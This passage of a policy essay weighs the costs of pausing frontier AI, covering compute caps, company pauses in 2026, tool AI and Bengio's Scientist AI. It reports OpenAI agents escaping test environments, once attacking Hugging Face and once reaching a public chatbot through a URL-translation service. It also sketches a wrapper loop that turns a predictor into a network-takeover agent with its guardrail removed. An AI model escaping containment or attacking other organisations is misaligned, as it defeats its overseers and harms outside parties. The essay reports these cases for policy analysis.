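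Larsen and Dean, who belong to the same group, later proposed a simpler cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research. Companies would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic method isn't robust enough for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about computing done outside the company and capabilities work logged under another purpose, and note that both can happen without anyone lying. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

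All these rules have to distinguish between uses of a chip, whereas the American export controls were based mainly on the chip's specifications. The same machine can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and generate training data in the afternoon, so the rules depend heavily on auditors.

### What a freeze in 2025 would have cost

Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that new models can be worth far more than old ones. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent matched that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

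If governments had frozen training in October 2025, developers could have improved the software around the older agent. But even if those improvements had tripled the agent's score, it would have stayed below 8 per cent.

The difference in value may be larger than the difference in scores. An agent that fails 97 projects out of 100 is nearly useless to a client, who has to check everything and redo almost all of it. Once it succeeds on 40 out of 100, trying it first can be worthwhile. This also weakens the argument from slow adoption, because a business that ignored such agents in 2025 may have been right to do so.

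Anyone who had predicted the cost of a freeze from how people used AI in October 2025 would probably have guessed much too low. But the index measures projects, not money, so the rise doesn't show that AI became 16 times as valuable in a year. The score also can't rise 16-fold again from 41 per cent.

Investors have also paid for growth that a pause would prevent or delay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about 200 times its cash flow for the first half of the year. He reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A pause that also covered its rivals would remove that fear. The chips could still serve customers, but ageing models might not earn enough to pay for them.

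Delayed medical progress is the harm from a pause that supporters of AI mention most often. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he entered the field because he expected AI to speed up biomedical research. He considers a full pause both "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of these benefits. If a pause delays a treatment by two years, resuming training does not make up for the loss to patients who would have received it in those years.

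That loss is very hard to estimate because scientists could keep using existing models, and a better model doesn't necessarily shorten a clinical trial. For the same reasons, the loss would mostly appear years after the pause began. A government that saw no shortfall in new treatments in the first year or two could conclude that the pause wasn't harming patients.

### What companies stopped in 2026

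OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026 while their customers kept using existing models. OpenAI did so after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and continued with smaller ones. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the pause would affect "further-out releases" and that new models would still arrive soon.

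On 20 September another agent escaped by sending queries to a public chatbot through a service that translates web addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues from such episodes that a deliberately slower pace may delay overall progress little or not at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided these setbacks. The argument is plausible for a modest slowdown, though it rests largely on one company's setbacks over one summer. It provides little evidence about a pause of several years, which would cause a much longer delay than those setbacks did.

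On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). No accident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It withdrew none of its current models. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

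Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, but this is weak evidence that investors consider a pause cheap. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions other likely causes. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters, and other AI companies' shares also rose. Investors were also reacting to a delay of six weeks, with every product still on sale.

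### Is a cheap pause a weak one?

A pause can be easy to bear because people have good existing models, or because the companies have given up very little. The AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time various measures would gain help distinguish these explanations. The figures in the table come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, except the last, which comes from Larsen and Dean.

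| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
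| A 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Runaway improvement of AI by AI | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians, and the ones for waiting periods assume companies apply the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. The figures come from a model of AI progress that nobody can check yet, made by people who want a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were a week, most of the six weeks would have been offset, because Anthropic's other research continued.

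Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements can both be right, because six weeks can matter to a company's market position and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the delay restrained Anthropic even less, because the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter pointed to the transferred staff as evidence of a real sacrifice. Outsiders can't settle this without figures like those Larsen and Dean want companies to publish.

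The 14-day wait drew the harshest criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that AI will be beyond human control after six more generations of models. Even if nothing useful happened during the waits, they would add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should abandon the project instead. He also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt them alone.

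Anthropic's measures therefore placed little burden on the public largely because they restrained little. Under the AI Futures Project's temporary stop, customers would keep every model they had and could get more computing, but frontier training would end entirely. In its first months, the stop might burden users hardly more than Anthropic's delay did, while restraining far more. The burden would grow every year as existing models fell further behind the models that users would otherwise have had.

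The more AI speeds up AI research, the more a company is slowed by a rule that limits it to models at least nine months old, so the rule may be a small burden only when there is little to restrain. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself could accept it as a minor precaution against a risk that worries others. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds compute caps about as good as such a rule or slightly better. It describes using both as ideal, because a cap slows progress immediately and a limit on newer models does more later.

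The AI Futures Project thinks an American pause could last about a year before China caught up. People might lose only a modest amount in a year without newer models. An international agreement could last for years or decades, so existing models would be a much worse substitute for the ones people would otherwise have had.

Existing models could also make the end of a long pause more dangerous. Companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, and could switch them to training as soon as the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this capacity "dry tinder" because it could make AI improve very fast. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then have to resume it in a worse position.

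### Harder to give up later

A pause that relied on existing models would encourage more people to depend on them. Companies would have two or three times as much computing power to sell, and there would be no newer models to wait for. Rojas describes Anthropic's coding and agent tools as already "deeply embedded" in business software.

That would be a problem if the existing models were later found to be too dangerous themselves, perhaps because new software had made them much better at hacking. The alternative would then be to work without them, and b would fall as firms let go of the staff who knew how to do so. Car air conditioners caused a similar problem in the 1990s, when the American government had to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

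OpenAI's second pause shows how much easier it is to stop a model that nobody outside the company uses. Within days of the escape, OpenAI halted training, testing and some use of its newest models, while ChatGPT and the service it sells to other companies continued as normal, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. If investigators had found the same fault in a model that thousands of businesses relied on, switching it off would have stopped those businesses' work.

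## Does frontier AI itself have a substitute?

Existing models can substitute for new ones only for a while, so a restriction meant to last for decades would need an alternative that can keep improving without becoming the kind of AI being restricted. Whether such an alternative exists depends on what people want from more capable AI. A hospital wants particular results, such as a new drug or a more accurate scan. An employer may want general labour from a system that can do whatever task comes up. Governments and AI companies also want an advantage over their rivals.

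### Storms and scans

Particular results are the easiest of these to get without frontier AI, because specialised AI already produces some of them very well. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well.

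Specialised AI also helps radiologists read mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8 per cent. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common, but the difference was not statistically significant.

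A hurricane model can't write malware or plan anything, so these tools pose very little of the risk that worries people about frontier AI. But hurricane forecasting and cancer detection suit specialised systems unusually well, because developers can train a model on the right answers. Weather services have decades of storm records, and hospitals know which women turned out to have cancer. Nobody has similar records for designing a treatment for a disease that doctors don't understand.

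People will have these tools whether or not governments restrict frontier AI, so their value is part of both B and b. A restriction takes away whatever frontier AI would have added to them, and we can't infer how much that is from good hurricane forecasts.

### Tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks it would be fairly little. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He would forbid systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans, and allow the rest, which he calls *tool AI*.

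AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is highly capable but narrow. A bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but can't do much else. Aguirre would also allow an "oracle", which could answer hard questions on any subject but would take no action. He thinks systems that combine two of the properties need much more care, though.

His plan would cap computing to stop the most powerful systems. It would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. The plan is meant to induce useful innovation, since the liability rule would give companies a financial reason to invent better tools and the caps would favour designs that need less computing.

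Aguirre suggests two ways to make tools more broadly useful. Developers could connect several specialised components so that people can follow what passes between them. Or they could use half of a permitted training budget to train a general model and the other half to make it superhuman in one field.

Some excellent AI tools need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a 100,000th as much computing to train as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. It would need no approval under MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues also explicitly exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars, and want the limits on research to be narrow enough that work on specialised AI can continue.

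Aguirre argues that medicine already has biologists, so it needs to give them better instruments, not replace them. He concedes that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost", but thinks they would be of little use if AI led to war or social collapse. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, agrees that less dangerous designs might provide many of the same benefits. But he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes.

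Self-driving cars somewhat support Carlsmith's view. Driving looks like a narrow task, but Aguirre himself notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for public roads. If many valuable tasks are like this, developers will keep making their tools more general to make them work.

Plenty of tool AI exists in late 2026, since the term covers everything from AlphaFold to hurricane models. The guarantees Aguirre wants for more autonomous tools are much less advanced. He asks for the probability that a system will exceed its limits and a reason to believe that figure, ideally a mathematical proof. When he wrote, programmers could prove only simple properties of quite short programs.

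### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded a non-profit called LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build something close to Aguirre's oracle. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design, which they call Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think current models can pick up goals that nobody gave them, partly by imitating people and partly because training rewards answers that people like. Scientist AI is supposed to predict what people and machines will do without having goals of its own.

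Before training, software would convert each source into statements and mark most of them as claims. If a website says a drug is safe, the training data would record that the website said so on a certain date. The model would then have to explain why someone would say that, rather than learn to repeat it. Only things like direct measurements and proven statements would be marked as facts.

Developers would then train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given this evidence. They would score it on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and never on what happens after somebody uses its answers, so it would get no reward for flattering or manipulating anyone.

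Finally, ordinary code that people can inspect would decide whether to release each answer. It would ask the predictor for the chance of harm if the answer is released, p₁, and if it is withheld, p₀, and calculate:

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If the result is above a chosen limit, the system gives no answer. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the chance of some harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the result is about 2.3, so a system with a limit of 2 would withhold the answer.

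Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many answers, that very few of the possible predictors would do this, and that nothing in the training favours them. They prove that, if their assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof does not cover ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. Much of the argument also depends on software that marks claims and facts. They describe what this software must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

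The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as AI that acts, and that Bengio's method would fall short in both theory and practice. LawZero does not yet have a product it could use to answer the practical criticism. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, whereas Anthropic alone has committed roughly 20,000 times as much to buying computing power.

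The first planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks what models such as Claude and Gemini do and blocks risky actions. It would then be used alongside frontier AI, much as iPS cells were at first used alongside embryonic stem cells. If it worked, it would make frontier models safer to use, which would weaken the case for restricting them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes another planned role that would bring it closer to being a substitute, in which it would suggest hypotheses to researchers in fields such as medicine and climate science.

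In October, Bengio (2026) published an appeal in Transformer to people at frontier AI companies, telling those who prioritise safety to leave. He doesn't treat the prospect of a guardrail as a reason to continue at the frontier.

### Work of any kind

Investors are paying for AI that can do much more than make forecasts and predict protein shapes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell its shares. Aguirre puts the world economy's output at about $100 trillion a year. It is hard to see how a company could earn close to $30 trillion unless its AI could do a large share of the work people are now paid to do.

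In 2026 general models did work that had seemed to require a specialist or a purpose-built system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports on a system, described in Nature in March, that uses general models to carry out research from first idea to finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop.

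General systems are not the best option for every task. Specialised models do very well at forecasting hurricanes. In research, passing peer review at a workshop is easier than at a main conference. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on messier ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they report that when they had frontier agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

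But a general model can be worth using even when a specialised tool would do the task better. Specialised tools have to be built first, and most office tasks are too small or too rare to justify building one. The Remote Labor Index, on which general agents improved quickly, covers many kinds of freelance work, and no collection of specialised tools is an obvious replacement for a worker who can do all of them.

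General labour is therefore much harder to replace than particular results. Anything that could do almost any job well and without supervision would have all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart. Embryo models made from stem cells have a similar problem, because they become more useful as they become more like the embryos the law protects.

The remaining alternative is people with better tools. Aguirre prefers this anyway, because he regards the wholesale replacement of workers as one of the harms of advanced AI. An employer who wants to cut the wage bill would count that replacement as a benefit. Even if the two agreed on everything the technology can do, they would disagree about both B and H, and so about what would be lost under a restriction.

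### How much would the next model add?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, even a short delay would lead to many deaths, and no specialised tool available today would make up for it.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to ask how to make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

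If they are right, the next model is worth less in its first few years than its abilities suggest. A government that restricted frontier AI could make up for some of the loss by reforming clinical trials, and patients might gain more from that than from another large training run. Better institutions would then be part of the substitute for frontier AI.

Slow trials delay the benefits of AI whatever the bottleneck, but they make a pause less harmful only if the bottleneck is the number of drugs that trials can take at once. In that case, a better model mostly makes the queue longer, so pausing does patients little harm. But if every drug needs eight years of testing, one that scientists discover three years late will reach patients three years late.

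Bottlenecks can also delay benefits more than harms. A hospital needs a regulator's approval for a new drug, but a criminal can launch a cyber-attack without anyone's approval. Some harms of a new model may therefore arrive before its medical benefits, which would favour restriction. Kapoor and colleagues, however, criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, and think making society more resilient is the most neglected defence.

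Carlsmith offers a way to compare the harm of waiting with the safety gained. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, another year of delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points or more. For humanity's long-term survival, a much smaller reduction would be enough, because Carlsmith uses a background risk from other catastrophes of 0.1 per cent a year.

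He thinks researchers could easily achieve such improvements for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also concludes that delaying more than a few years would usually not be worthwhile, in an analysis that counts only people alive today. Both calculations assume that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits, so someone who expects less from it can accept a longer delay.

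### An advantage over rivals

A government that gives up frontier AI while its rival continues can't recover its lead by building excellent medical tools. A lead exists only as long as someone else is behind, whereas a better hurricane forecast saves lives whatever forecasts other countries have.

This is a large part of Amodei's objection to a pause. Besides pointing to the benefits, he says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He also believes that careful companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He does want AI to advance more slowly, with democratic countries coordinating with each other and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian ones.

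How much a country would lose by falling behind is less clear than the debate often suggests. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

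Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. That supports a modest slowdown, but a lead of months is too short for a pause of many years. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years, so they want the United States to pause its AI research and then try very hard to negotiate with China. Under their plan, the United States would resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

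### If the rivals stop too

If a limit binds every rival, they may no longer need the advantage a technology would give them, even if nothing else provides it. A fireworks maker asked for a federal ban on white phosphorus for this reason. Carlsmith argues that restraint could be easier with AI, because a country might prefer to hold back whenever its rival does, even if nobody forces it to.

In his example, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60 per cent chance if your rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 per cent. To compare these outcomes, suppose that a world led by your country is worth 100 to you, a world led by your rival 50, a shared world 75 and extinction 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to build superintelligence first.

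| | Your rival rushes | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 35 | 50 |
| You hold back | 20 | 67.5 |

You do better by matching your rival, whether it rushes (35 rather than 20) or holds back (67.5 rather than 50). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does.

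The result depends heavily on beliefs. You would rush even against a rival who held back if you thought a shared world was worth less than about 56, or if you thought the risk was low. For example, if rushing alone carried a 5 per cent chance of extinction and holding back carried 1 per cent, rushing alone would be worth 95 and holding back about 74. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. A government that believed this about its own project might want the lead whatever its rivals did, and only an agreement with inspections and penalties would hold it back. Carlsmith adds that a country that doesn't believe in the risk at all may not want such an agreement.

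An agreement could in principle freeze every country where it is and so preserve the leader's advantage. Carlsmith doubts this would happen in practice. Lagging countries would have time to catch up, and the leader might have to reveal its methods to show that its next model was safe. There is no neutral body that both Washington and Beijing would trust with those secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead.

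Rivals might also compete in whatever the agreement left out, as navies did with cruisers after a treaty limited battleships. Specialised military AI would be a likely area of competition if governments exempted narrow systems too broadly.

Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a worldwide limit could concentrate power. One country might use overwhelming military strength to impose it, or governments might merge all frontier AI into a single project. Checking for secret research could also require frightening amounts of surveillance. He still thinks governments should prepare to slow AI down, and that an international limit could hold for at least a few years. But he warns that the trade-offs could eventually favour going ahead even if some risk remained.

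### From tool to agent

Even an agreement that every country obeyed could fail if permitted tools were easy to convert into forbidden ones. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable, general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

A short program could turn a system that only answers questions into an agent, even though the system itself would still only make predictions. To take over a company's computer network, for example, the program could list possible next steps, ask the system which is most likely to succeed, carry out that step and repeat. Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to refuse dangerous requests of this kind, but a person who had a copy of the predictor could run it without the guardrail.

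Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in an agent, and LawZero is researching agents built on it that would be safer than current ones. But if others built such agents carelessly, the predictor would go from being a substitute for frontier AI to being a workaround for restrictions on it.

Aguirre's suggestion of training a general model and then specialising it has a related weakness. The model would still have its general abilities, and a little further training can bring out many of them. A developer could also call a general model a medical one to qualify for an exemption, much as chip sellers can change how they market a chip. A tool that stays narrow can still be dangerous, which is why Aguirre would put an expert system for virology under stricter rules even if it could do nothing else and never acted by itself.

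Work on specialised tools can also produce better ways of training general ones. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by requiring medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods. If inspectors found a new method in a model for reading scans, they would treat it as evidence of forbidden research. The rule would make the exemption for narrow AI harder to abuse, but it would stop developers from using new methods to improve the tools that are supposed to replace frontier AI.
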